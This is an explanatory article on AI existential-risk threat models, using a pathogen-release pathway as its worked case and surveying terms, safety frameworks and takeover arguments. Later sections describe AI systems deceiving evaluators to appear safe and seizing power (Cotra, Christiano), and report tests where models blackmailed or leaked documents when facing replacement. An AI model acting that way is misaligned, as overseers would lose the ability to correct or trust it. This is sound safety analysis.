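# Threat models of existential catastrophe from advanced AI, with biological misuse as the worked case

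## What a threat model of AI catastrophe describes

A threat model of AI catastrophe describes one specific causal pathway from an AI system to severe harm. It identifies who or what acts, which of the system's capabilities that actor uses, the steps that follow, and the outcome. Computer security specialists used the term first. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, were using it by 2021. Specialists in AI governance, who study the rules and institutions around AI, adopted it soon afterwards.

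### Catastrophes, and the models that might cause them

The worst outcome in this literature is an existential catastrophe, which the philosopher Toby Ord defined in 2020 as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, and Bales both use Ord's phrase, and Bales treats human extinction as the paradigm case. A pandemic that left no survivors would meet this definition. So would people permanently losing control of their future to AI systems, even if they survived, because the definition concerns what humanity could still become.

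A global catastrophe causes harm on the scale of millions of deaths, or severely disrupts the world order, but recovery is possible. An example is a pandemic that kills ten million people while governments, farms and laboratories keep working. The scale comes from *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which mentions several million fatalities in its definition of catastrophic risk.

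The death toll alone doesn't separate the two. What separates them is permanence, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways in which civilisation could fail, writes the gap as a product:

P(E and C) = P(C) × (1 − Q)

Here C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI helps to bring about. E is reaching any of the permanent endpoints under assessment, which concern human survival, civilisation and human agency. Q is the probability that humanity avoids all of those endpoints after C. The existential risk that runs through this catastrophe is P(C) × (1 − Q). With invented numbers, if P(C) is 2% and Q is 95%, that risk is 0.1%. An argument that addresses only P(C) describes a global catastrophe, and a separate argument is needed to show that the survivors could not rebuild. The paper also allows for people permanently losing their agency without an acute catastrophe,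 a risk that this product does not include.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. GPT-4 was one in early 2023 but no longer is. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, Matthijs Maas's 2023 review for the Institute for Law & AI, lists definitions that use different criteria. Some go by the amount of computation used in training, such as 10^26 operations or an amount within a factor of ten of GPT-4's. Others compare a model with the best ones of the day, and a few depend on whether its capabilities could threaten public safety. For a threat model, comparing a model with the best of its day is more useful than fixing an amount of computation, since an attacker gains from what a model can do, however much computation went into training it.

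In one simple threat model, a small group with some laboratory training uses a frontier model to get through a stage of work that would otherwise have stopped it, releases a pathogen, and sets off a pandemic that kills millions. This description lacks detail, but it has an actor, a capability, some steps and an outcome.

### Which stretch of the causal chain it covers

Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, a post from a research group that studies AI strategy, describes threat models as "proximal pathways to existential catastrophes" (and notes that people also call them hazards, failure modes or simply x-risks). Proximal means close to the catastrophe in the causal chain. The opposite is distal. A single chain, with the biological case at its end, shows the difference:

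1. Several companies compete to release the most capable model, and each expects a delay to cost it customers.
2. The national regulator has few staff and no power to demand tests before a release.
3. One company cuts its safety training short, and its model still answers some dangerous requests that it should refuse.
4. The company releases the model.
5. A small group that intends mass harm gains access and uses the model for help with work it could not finish alone.
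6. The group produces a pathogen and releases it.
7. The outbreak outruns the response of the health services, and millions die.
8. Government, trade and food supply break down so widely that humanity never recovers.

Competition, the weak regulator and the failure in training are distal causes. The threat model starts at step 5. It assumes the first four steps have happened, so a model with the relevant capability and a gap in its refusals exists, and the group can access it. If the chain stops at step 7, the outcome is a global catastrophe. The earlier steps don't by themselves make step 8 likely.

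"Proximal" refers to position in the chain, not to speed. *Advanced AI governance* (Maas, 2023), a literature review, includes the gradual and irretrievable ceding of human power to AI systems, which could take decades, among the scenarios in which AI directly causes an existential catastrophe.

Some definitions start the chain earlier. Maas quotes a 2021 definition by the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, in which a threat model combines a development model with a risk model. The development model explains how people arrive at artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI system that matches humans across most kinds of intellectual work), and the risk model explains how AGI leads to existential catastrophe. Including development makes sense for a takeover by an AI system, because the way developers train a system affects whether it would seek power. It matters less for misuse, because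 the group in step 5 needs a capable model and access to it, and the commercial pressures that made the model available make little difference to the group.

Still, a threat model that leaves out the distal part omits causes that can persist after one pathway is blocked. If better refusals stop the group in step 5, the competition and the weak regulator remain, and a gap in the next model may open a different pathway, such as cyberattacks. Studying threat models one at a time can also lead people to treat them as independent, when one distal cause can make several of them more likely. Adding up separate estimates then gives a poor idea of how often several threats occur together.

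Some catastrophes may have hardly any proximal stretch to describe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts the usual decisive picture, in which an extremely powerful AI system sets off a sudden catastrophe, with an accumulative one, in which many smaller AI risks compound and cascade over time until they amount to an existential catastrophe. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* makes the related point that a technology can do harm even when nobody misuses it and it works as intended, as fossil fuels have harmed the climate. An analyst who looks only for an attacker or a malfunction would miss this kind of harm.

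Lesser harms also affect how likely later steps in the chain are. Convergence Analysis gives the example of AI-enabled misinformation, which is not existential in itself but might weaken a society's ability to respond to other threats. An accident might instead serve as a warning and improve the response to later threats.

It is more useful to describe the proximal part of a threat model precisely enough that evidence could count against it, and to record distal causes, such as market competition, as assumptions it depends on. A threat model that instead started with market competition could end in almost any outcome, so nobody could test it.

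### What a complete threat model states

A full description has six parts. The right-hand column fills them in for the biological case, by stage and type of actor only.

| Part | What it settles | Biological example |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who or what carries out the harmful steps: a person, a group, a state or an AI system | A small group with some laboratory training |
| Capability | What the AI system contributes | Expert advice at a stage where the group would otherwise stall |
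| Steps | The events in order, each leading to the next | Planning, production, release, spread |
| Conditions | What has to hold for each step to succeed | Access to the model; enough skill, money and time; spread faster than the response |
| Safeguards | What stands in the way of each step | Refusals and monitoring by the developer; law enforcement; public health measures |
| Outcome | The state of the world at the end | Millions of deaths, with or without recovery |

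Published threat models often lack some of these elements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of the documents in which AI companies set out how they will manage severe risks, quotes one developer's account of its scenarios, which may specify the tasks for which an actor would use the model, the capabilities the actor would exploit, or the other tools involved. The developer concedes that this covers only "an essential part of the end-to-end pathway", because a catastrophe depends on much that lies outside the model. A scenario that omits the outside conditions and safeguards can support the claim that the model helps, but not, by itself, the claim that a catastrophe would follow. The review gave the developer's framework 50% for how precisely it defines its method.

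Carlsmith's report, for example, states the conditions explicitly by breaking the argument about power-seeking AI into numbered premises, each conditional on the ones before it. The first is that it will be possible and affordable to build the relevant systems by 2070, and the last is that the disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe. Because that last claim is a separate premise, a reader can accept the whole pathway and still dispute how bad the outcome would be.

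The earlier *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) includes both the events and conditions that could lead to catastrophe and the interventions that could avoid it. The catastrophe it models is the seizure of control by an AI much more intelligent than humans. It combines fault trees, which engineers use to work out which combinations of events would produce a given failure, with influence diagrams, which represent decisions as well as events.

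### From computer security to AI policy

In computer security, a threat model begins with an assumption about the attacker. A company might assume that intruders know one or two undisclosed software flaws, want to copy confidential files, and have a helper inside the company who lacks administrator rights. Its engineers then ask whether the defences would hold against such an attacker. They accept that the assumption leaves out other attackers because it gives them a question they can answer.

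Alignment researchers faced the same trade-off when they adopted the term. Neel Nanda's December 2021 overview of threat models, which Maas lists among the main surveys, ties research agendas to specific stories of how AGI could cause an existential catastrophe. Nanda acknowledged that each added detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to come true, so he tried to reduce each threat model to a short set of assumptions.

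There were few such stories to survey. Nanda asked Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, why people had written so little about concrete threat models. Christiano guessed that one reason was that anything concrete is almost certainly wrong, and it is demoralising to publish a story when a better-informed reader will spot the mistake at once. Another was that writing one is slow, hard work, with no obvious use for the result. The two also used the term slightly differently. Christiano thought of a threat model as a model of the whole space of threats, which each researcher could build privately, while Nanda meant one piece of that space. Nanda's sense, unlike Christiano's, leads to descriptions other people can check.

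In November 2022, *Threat Model Literature Review*, by Kenton, Shah, Lindner and colleagues, compared existing accounts and defined terms that those accounts had left vague. For example, "agentic planning" means that a system makes and carries out plans to pursue objectives, using a model of the world.

In AI governance, the term acquired a wider meaning. *Components of strategic clarity* (2022), Maas's post on what the field needed to know before it could choose policies, listed "direct existential threat models" alongside "indirect effects on existential risk factors", and called only the direct kind threat models. His November 2023 literature review for the Institute for Law & AI uses the term for both kinds and for a third group, general arguments for concern. The direct threat models are scenarios in which AI itself brings about the catastrophe. The indirect ones include ways AI might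 weaken the conditions that keep other dangers in check, such as international stability or a reliable supply of information.

Biological misuse is hard to place in this division. Maas puts it on the direct side, with separate entries for AI that speeds up research into dangerous weapons and for AI that makes dual-use biotechnology accessible to more people. But he says his scheme draws loosely on Clarke's *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* (2022), which distinguishes AI as the cause of an existential catastrophe "in itself" from AI that exacerbates other sources of existential risk. An engineered pandemic was a danger before frontier models existed, so on Clarke's distinction it would more naturally belong with the other sources. The steps of the pathway are the same under either heading, but if AI adds to an older danger, the risk that would remain without AI has to be subtracted from the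 estimate.

Maas's companion review of concepts lists threat models among the technical "strategic parameters" of AI governance, along with the expected pace of AI development and the feasibility of aligning advanced systems. Strategic parameters are features of the world that determine which interventions are appropriate or workable. Two officials who disagree about whether a small group or a runaway AI system is more likely to cause a catastrophe will want different laws, even if both reason well.

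### What people use threat models for

Nanda's overview was about choosing research. A researcher extrapolates from current AI to a specific story of catastrophe, looks for problems in present or future systems that would make the story more likely, and tries to solve them now. Different stories lead to different work. A researcher who expects AI systems to run a world that humans no longer understand has reason to study how to keep those systems comprehensible, while one who expects a single system with a subtly wrong objective has reason to study how training produces objectives.

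Developers use threat models to choose tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a framework in which the company tests whether its model can "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning roughly that the actor could not carry it out without the model. A worrying result leads to further threat modelling along the same causal pathway, to find out whether the catastrophe is achievable or whether other barriers remain. Because the scenario determines what testers look for, a poorly chosen one can make a dangerous model look harmless.

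A threat model also helps planners choose safeguards. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* distinguishes sorting risks by their general attributes, which helps to find measures that apply broadly, from mapping the pathway to a particular harm, which helps to find measures that would interrupt it. Mapping the biological chain shows that refusals act at step 5 and public health at step 7, so strengthening one does not repair the other.

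Convergence Analysis extends this to whole strategies. A planner imagines several plausible futures and asks how a policy would affect each threat model in each of them. Convergence Analysis considers it unsettled which threat models are both plausible and truly existential. It suggests that descriptions of success may guide strategy better, since it is easier to plan towards one outcome than away from many. It also warns that the strategy that most reduces existential risk from AI may not be the one that most reduces existential risk overall, because AI might improve humanity's ability to deal with other dangers. This conflict could easily arise in biology, where a restriction that keeps a model from helping an attacker may also keep it from helping vaccine developers.

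## Choosing between threat model, hazard, failure mode and risk scenario

Convergence Analysis lists "hazard" and "failure mode" among other names for a threat model. Engineers and risk managers used both terms long before AI researchers did, and they mean something narrower by each. A hazard is where a pathway begins, and a failure mode is one way part of a system can break down. Company policies and official documents add more names, such as threat scenario, red line and risk source. The choice matters because each term emphasizes one part of the pathway and leaves readers to fill in the rest.

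### Hazards, events and consequences

Risk-management standards provide the most orderly definitions, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* adopts five of them. Risk is the effect of uncertainty on an objective. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A risk source is anything that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination. An event is an occurrence or a change in circumstances, and a consequence is an outcome of an event that affects objectives.

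In the paper's version of the biological case, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a biological agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The same model could help medical researchers, so its capability is only a potential source of harm. The attacker is missing from this three-part summary but appears in a separate flowchart, between the hazard and the event.

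The paper acknowledges that the line between a hazard and other risk sources is partly a matter of judgement. Easy access to the model, weak monitoring and an unprepared health service can all combine with the model's capability to produce risk. The paper singles out capability because it has both good and bad uses and developers already test for it. A health ministry could reasonably call the pathogen the hazard and treat the model as one risk source among several. Both choices fit the definitions, so a writer who mentions "the hazard" should say what it is.

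The scheme suits misuse, where harm begins at a clear moment, but it fits some other risks badly. When the paper applies it to environmental damage from AI, the hazard is energy-intensive data centres, and no single event triggers the harm because emissions build up continuously. For geopolitical risk, the hazard is an unstable international environment and almost anything could be the event, so the scheme adds very little information.

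### Failure modes and points of no return

In safety engineering, a failure mode is a particular way a component or system can stop working. A valve can stick open or stick shut, for example, with different effects. In a Failure Modes and Effects Analysis, engineers list the ways each part of a system can fail and score them on factors such as how often they occur and how easily someone would detect them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses "failure-mode analysis" more loosely, for a conceptual study of pathways and the barriers along them, without scores or a probability of extinction. In its account, the barriers that can fail include evaluation, containment, governance, recovery and the AI system's own alignment.

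To cover misuse, the term "failure mode" has to include failures of control as well as malfunctions. A model that gives an attacker correct and useful advice has not malfunctioned in the way a stuck valve has, and an analyst who checked only the accuracy of its answers would find nothing wrong. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* separates models that succeed at something people do not want from models that fail at something people do want, and it classes biological misuse as the first kind. The failures in the biological case are therefore mostly failures of control: the model does not refuse, a monitoring team overlooks an account, or a health service responds too late.

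Failure-mode accounts of AI takeover sometimes end at a point of no return, a state in which an existential catastrophe has not yet happened but is very likely. A misaligned AI system might gain so large an advantage that nobody could oppose it. Or many systems together might gain influence, without any one dominating, until people could no longer correct their course. Analysts who stop there don't have to guess which of many possible endings would follow.

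The drawback is that the last step becomes an assumption. This assumption is fairly easy to defend for a takeover, since a system that nobody can oppose could also block attempts at recovery. It is harder to defend for a pandemic, because governments, doctors and survivors can still change the outcome for months or years after a release. Neither the release nor the millionth death is therefore a point of no return in this sense.

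### Threat scenarios, red lines and yellow lines

AI companies often write of "threat scenarios". Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* starts from a set of catastrophic outcomes. The company uses threat modelling to develop scenarios that lead to each outcome, then identifies the capabilities that would let a threat actor carry out those scenarios. Threat modelling is thus the activity that produces threat scenarios. In a passage from Meta quoted by the technology site Wccftech, these scenarios describe how different actors might use a frontier model to bring about a catastrophic outcome. They cover states and non-state groups and distinguish high-skilled from low-skilled actors, which is sensible because advice that greatly helps a novice may be useless to a state laboratory.

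Meta has since changed the causal test it applies to these scenarios. Its earlier thresholds depended on how far a model would "uniquely enable" one of them. Meta announced a revised policy in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (April 2026). Under that policy, according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, a model reaches the "high risk" threshold when its capabilities could "substantially contribute" to any threat scenario. If two companies offer equally capable models, then read literally, neither model uniquely enables an attack, because the attacker could use the other one, but both could still contribute substantially. Documents that both refer to "threat scenarios" can therefore differ on whether the same model is dangerous.

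Meta's revised policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, also has threat scenarios for loss of control, where the AI system itself may be the harmful actor. So "threat" in this usage doesn't require a human attacker.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) separates outcomes from scenarios by colour. Red lines are unacceptable outcomes. Yellow lines are early warnings, defined as concrete threat scenarios that could contribute to those outcomes. Each scenario combines a deployment environment, a threat source and an enabling capability. The framework also sorts models into zones. Green allows routine deployment with monitoring, yellow requires stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and red requires suspending development or deployment.

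The laboratory tested 18 models available by July 2025, all well behind today's frontier. For biological and chemical risks, it could not rule out that most of them were in the yellow zone, and it called for detailed threat modelling before anyone made a stronger claim. That caution was right, because its biological tests supply only part of a threat scenario. They covered hazardous knowledge, troubleshooting of laboratory work and refusals, which help show what a model can and will do, but not who would use it or in what setting. The laboratory acknowledges a similar limit for collusion between AI agents, and assigns that risk no zone because the relationship between capability and risk is not enough to assess it.

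### Vulnerability and exposure

The vocabularies so far start from the AI system or from an attacker. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, draw on disaster studies to bring in the society that suffers the harm:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is an external source of danger. Vulnerability is a weakness in social, political, economic or legal systems that makes people more likely to succumb to the hazard. Exposure is the number, extent and kind of points of contact between the two. A major earthquake, for example, creates a risk only if buildings or institutions are in an earthquake zone (exposure) and cannot withstand the shaking (vulnerability).

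Several of the vulnerabilities that Liu and colleagues describe apply to a pandemic. Distrust of the authorities can undermine an emergency response, and the world lacks effective global institutions for managing a crisis. Liu and colleagues distinguish vulnerabilities that come with being human, such as the need for frequent food and water, from those that result from omission, negligence or a deliberate choice. Vulnerability can be hard to separate from exposure. They class dense travel networks and greetings that involve physical contact as vulnerabilities, but both could equally count as exposure, since they determine how often infection reaches new people.

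Nobody could calculate the formula, because its factors have no units. It means that reducing any factor reduces the risk. Liu and colleagues allow for exceptions where preparation would hardly matter, such as a physics accident that made the Earth's whole neighbourhood uninhabitable. The death toll of a pandemic, by contrast, depends heavily on how people respond. They mainly object that research on existential risk has concentrated on hazards. A neat technical remedy, such as more capacity to produce vaccines, can then give policymakers a false sense of security and an excuse to avoid slower institutional reform.

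"Vulnerability" also has an established meaning in computer security, where it is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. A report that uses the word should therefore make clear whether the weakness is in software, the model's safeguards or a society.

### Why the EU Code says "risk modelling"

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* uses the term "systemic risk modelling" instead of "threat modelling", which its glossary says "has a specific meaning in cybersecurity", though it acknowledges that people often use the two interchangeably. The chapter belongs to the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary tool that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. The glossary defines systemic risk modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways through which a systemic risk from a model might materialise. A systemic risk is, roughly, a large-scale risk specific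 to the most capable general-purpose models. The choice of term may have influence outside Europe. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the chapter may indicate the norms that will shape expectations of AI developers worldwide.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from an industry body that AI companies founded, uses "threat model" in the cybersecurity sense. An organisation building a threat model makes assumptions about an attacker and decides which vulnerabilities and hostile intentions are in scope. It typically starts with the worst outcomes, which it can identify with the help of past attacks such as NotPetya, destructive malware that spread around the world in 2017.

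The European Commission's Code needs this narrower meaning for another purpose, which is to have developers specify which threat actors their security should keep away from their models. One such actor is comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation, with major attack infrastructure but no prior access to the company. If "threat modelling" also covered how a released model might contribute to a pandemic, readers could easily confuse attacks on the model with harm people do with it.

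The broader term is also preferable because, as *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* points out, "threat modelling" implies a threat actor, and some AI risks have no clear one. In the paper's pathway for gradual loss of control, AI displaces human labour and people lose their autonomy without anyone intending it. Some biological risks also lack an attacker. The Code's definition of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk includes accidents as well as attacks, so it would cover a laboratory accident to which a model's bad advice contributed.

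"Risk modelling" already has a meaning in finance, where a risk model is usually a mathematical representation of a system, often with probability distributions. The same paper chooses "risk pathway modeling" so that readers don't expect numbers from its flowcharts. All of these terms already mean something in another profession, so a one-line definition at the start of a document is more useful than searching for the perfect word.

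### The biological case in each vocabulary

| Vocabulary | Description of the case | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A small group with some laboratory training uses a frontier model to get past a stage where it would have stalled, releases a pathogen and causes millions of deaths | Accidents, and the distal causes that made the model available |
| Hazard, event, consequence | A model with biological capabilities; a release; mass injury and death | The actor, and the steps between the hazard and the event |
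| Failure mode | Refusals do not trigger, monitoring misses the group, and the health services respond too late | The group's aims and skills, and how much the model helped |
| Threat scenario | A low-skilled, non-state actor uses the model to bring about a catastrophic outcome | Other routes to the same outcome, and whether society recovers |
| Red and yellow lines | Red: an attack with mass casualties. Yellow: a group could get substantial help towards one from the model as deployed | How likely the attack is, and what happens afterwards |
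| Risk source and risk scenario | Sources: the model's capability, how the developer releases it, and the number and motivation of malicious actors. Scenario: a group uses the model in an attack | How the sources combine, until someone models the pathway |
| Hazard, vulnerability, exposure | The pathogen; distrust of health authorities and weak crisis institutions; the contacts through which infection spreads | Who acts, and in what order things happen |

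"Hazard" refers to the model in one row and the pathogen in another, so two specialists could agree that "the hazard has grown" when one means a more capable model and the other means a more dangerous outbreak.

A threat model and a risk scenario are also easy to confuse, because both describe a sequence of events. A threat model covers a type of actor and a type of pathway. A risk scenario is one concrete instance, and might specify that the group had four members, the outbreak began in winter and the government took three weeks to recognise it. One threat model can cover many scenarios. Under the EU Code, developers write scenarios for each risk they have identified, then build on those scenarios when they model the risk.

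### Mistaking a capability for a harm

A test of a model's biological knowledge provides evidence about a hazard, but not about the other steps that would have to occur before anyone died. Developers' thresholds make this easy to forget. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), capability thresholds are the most common type in biosafety because capability is easier to measure than risk, although they measure risk less directly.

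Meta's ratings of one of its models illustrate the difference. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* rates the model "high risk" without safeguards, because Meta could not rule out that a public release in that state would materially contribute to the company's threat scenarios. After checking the safeguards, including refusals, Meta rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower". Both ratings can be correct because one describes the model without safeguards and the other describes it with them. However, both are Meta's own judgements, and the lower rating depends on the safeguards continuing to work.

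People can make the opposite mistake and treat a safeguard as if it removed the capability. If an attacker strips out the refusals or steals the model, the capability is still there. The European Commission's Code lists susceptibility to each attack as a risk source, separate from the model's capabilities.

### Mistaking one scenario for the whole risk

Suppose a biological catastrophe could come from a small group using a frontier model, a state weapons programme or a laboratory accident, with invented annual probabilities of 0.2%, 0.1% and 0.3%. The total is about 0.6% a year. A safeguard that completely blocked the small group would leave 0.4%, or two thirds of the risk. It would leave more if the group could switch to another company's model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues more generally that blocking an essential step can lower the risk of one pathway, but that a claim about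 overall risk must also account for alternative routes and shared weaknesses.

Companies can make this error in their safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most of the 12 policies it assessed scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The policies tended to concentrate on predefined categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A company can therefore keep all its commitments about the scenarios it chose and still miss a different scenario that occurs.

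A safeguard against one scenario can make another worse. Liu and colleagues give the example of AI-enhanced surveillance, which might help to stop someone engineering a pandemic but could also help a totalitarian regime identify people to repress.

The same error can lead people to dismiss a risk too quickly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* illustrates a sudden loss of control with a fictional story in which a superintelligent AI creates bioweapons and builds drones. A reader who finds the drones absurd may dismiss the general argument that such a system could take control, even though the argument doesn't depend on them. A vivid story doesn't strengthen that argument either.

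### A rule for choosing the term

The safest rule is to choose the term that matches the part of the pathway the evidence describes. Evidence of what a model can do describes a "hazard", and evidence of how a control breaks down describes a "failure mode". In both cases, the specific capability or control should be named. Evidence about a society's weaknesses belongs under "vulnerability", and evidence about its contact with the danger belongs under "exposure". A single sequence of events, imagined or historical, is a "risk scenario", however detailed. "Threat model" applies only when the description runs from an actor, through a capability and a series of steps, to an outcome. If nobody in the description acts as the threat, "risk pathway" is more accurate.

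## Writing a pathway that can be checked

A description can run all the way from an actor to an outcome and still be impossible to test. "A misaligned AI system gains power and humanity loses control" is an example, because no event next year could show it to be wrong. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* lays pathways out in stages so that people can design tests and safeguards for each one. A writer can get most of the way there with five moves:

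1. Fix the end state, preferably with a date.
2. Work backwards. Ask what has to be true just before the end state, then just before that, until the answers describe the present or something the writer is willing to assume.
3. Name the actor at each step, since it can change along the way.
4. Split the path into steps that could each fail while the earlier ones hold.
5. For each step, write down what people would observe if it were false.

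Working backwards helps because a story told forwards tends to leave out the things that fail to happen. Suppose the end state is that, by 2070, AI systems have permanently taken power from nearly everyone. People must then have failed to take the power back, which is easy to leave unexplained when working forwards. Before that, the systems must have gained a great deal of power, so somebody must have put them to use where they could gain it. Before that, somebody must have had the ability and a reason to build them. This is roughly Joe Carlsmith's argument in reverse order.

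### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power today, such as scientific research or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that have a reasonably accurate model of what gaining power over people would achieve. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. He worries that because power helps with almost any objective, a planning system with a faulty objective would have a reason to take power from people.

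He gave each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true. He also explained most of his doubts, and much of the last column here comes from them.

| Premise | Probability | Running product | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, people can build APS systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% | Progress stalls before systems outperform the best humans at such tasks |
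| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Collections of specialised tools do the valuable work |
| 3. Systems that avoid unintended power-seeking are much harder to build than systems that don't but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | Ordinary tests expose the problem before release, and training removes it |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways that together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | Smaller incidents lead developers and governments to fix the fault |
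| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | People regain control after a very large failure |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | A good argument that humanity's potential survives it |

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that break one of the premises. For example, a laboratory might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%. His note gave only the new total, so readers can't tell which premise he now thought more likely.

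The figures are shaky, as he said himself. When he tried low and high estimates for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations seemed important that day. He chose 2070 partly because many readers could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or falsified. The sixth premise can't be checked in the same way, because it is partly a moral judgement about what humanity could have become.

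A premise can also be too broad to test directly. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument as a set of closely related claims. One is that some AI systems will be aware of being AI systems and of whether they are in training or in use. Testers can look for this awareness now, without waiting to see who holds power in 2070.

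The step from planning to power-seeking needs its own explanation. *Threat Model Literature Review* includes an account by Rohin Shah, which starts with an idealised planner that generates every possible plan, predicts the consequences, scores each plan by the number of paperclips it produces, and carries out the one with the highest score. One plan prints nonsense for ever and produces no extra paperclips. Another spends the designers' money on a million paperclips before they notice and switch the system off. A third does what people want while secretly preparing to escape their control, and then makes paperclips on an astronomical scale. The planner chooses the third plan because it scores highest, even though the scoring rule doesn't mention power.

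A real system could only approximate this search, because the full search takes far too much computation. Shah and his co-reviewers also noted that the third plan is much more complex than the other two, so a system might be less likely to generate it. They countered that many dangerous plans have short descriptions. Neither point settles what an approximate planner would do, which the review listed as a key uncertainty.

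### How training might produce a system that seeks power

Carlsmith says little about how developers would arrive at an APS system. Shah argued in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment* that a model of the risk helps researchers think of solutions, but they also need a model of development to know whether those solutions would apply to real systems. Both models have to use the same notion of AGI, or researchers could solve a problem in a kind of system that nobody builds.

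In Paul Christiano's account of influence-seeking systems, training amounts to a huge search for policies (rules for choosing what to do) that score well on some objective. A policy that seeks influence would score well on most objectives at first, because a system without influence can best gain it by doing what its overseers want. Good behaviour during training therefore doesn't distinguish this policy from the one the overseers hoped for.

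In Christiano's story, an AI system obeys until it is powerful enough to gain more influence by disobeying. People would probably learn of the problem from serious failures, such as an AI-run corporation stealing the money it manages. By then they might depend on AI systems too heavily to withdraw them. Later, during a period of heightened vulnerability, one system does something catastrophic. This changes conditions for the other systems, which then fail too, and people cannot recover control.

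The thefts make the story easier to check because they would happen before the catastrophe. If heavily automated companies ran for years without such thefts, that would count against the story, though not decisively. According to *Threat Model Literature Review*, the story is less convincing about why training would find an influence-seeking policy than about why training would reward one that appeared. The review also asks why governments would not keep humans in charge of military decisions, since doing so might leave people with a physical defence.

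Ajeya Cotra fills in more of the training. She considers a single company that trains one model, "Alex", by predicting large amounts of data and then learning from human feedback on diverse tasks. She makes three assumptions. Companies race to train powerful models, this training method scales far enough to automate science, and companies take only the most basic precautions against a takeover. From there the path has five steps:

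1. Evaluators train Alex to be competent and to behave safely as far as they can judge.
2. Alex becomes a creative planner that can pursue open-ended, long-term goals.
3. It develops an accurate picture of its situation, including how people trained it and how its evaluators think.
4. While people remain in control, it earns more reward by appearing safe, and by deceiving them where that raises its score.
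5. After the company deploys many copies to do research, human control slips and Alex has a reason to seize power.

Alex might want reward itself or some other goal that training left behind. Either way, power would let it direct its own time and resources, and people trying to regain control would be an obstacle. The fourth step explains why better human ratings may not help. They would give Alex a more accurate idea of what evaluators like, but might not change what it wants. Cotra was more hopeful about supervising how a model reaches an answer, rather than the answer itself, and about selecting models by examining their internal workings.

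Her conclusion depends on the three assumptions. If a company takes serious precautions and avoids a takeover, that does not refute her argument, because one of its assumptions no longer holds. To judge the overall risk, a reader still has to estimate how likely the assumptions are. But the assumptions also help a reader identify which precautions would make one of them false, and therefore what to ask a company about.

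### Experiments that bear on the takeover pathway

In 2022, the DeepMind reviewers saw the limited evidence of emergent power-seeking in machine-learning systems as a weakness in Christiano's account. Researchers have since tested some of the steps more directly. In *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers harmless business goals and placed them in simulated companies, where they could send emails and read confidential information. Some then received information that the company planned to replace them, or that its new direction conflicted with their goal. Models from every developer sometimes resorted to harmful acts such as blackmail or leaking documents.

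This supports a narrow part of the fourth premise, that a system can choose harmful means when its goal is under threat. It is much weaker evidence of how often that would happen outside a test. Anthropic had designed the situations so that the models had few other ways to succeed, and it reported no such cases in real deployments at that time. Blackmail in a simulated office is also far less harmful than a trillion dollars of damage.

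A second experiment concerns the third premise and Cotra's third and fourth steps. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or hiding information. Across their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. This is weaker evidence against the third premise than it first appears, because the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition partly explained the improvement. The true effect of the training is therefore smaller than the measured fall, by an unknown amount.

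The second premise has become easier to judge since 2021. By 2026, companies were selling AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks on a computer, so there is a market for planning. It is harder to tell from sales whether there is also a market for systems with strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense, as opposed to systems that carry out long chains of narrower steps.

### Decline without a takeover

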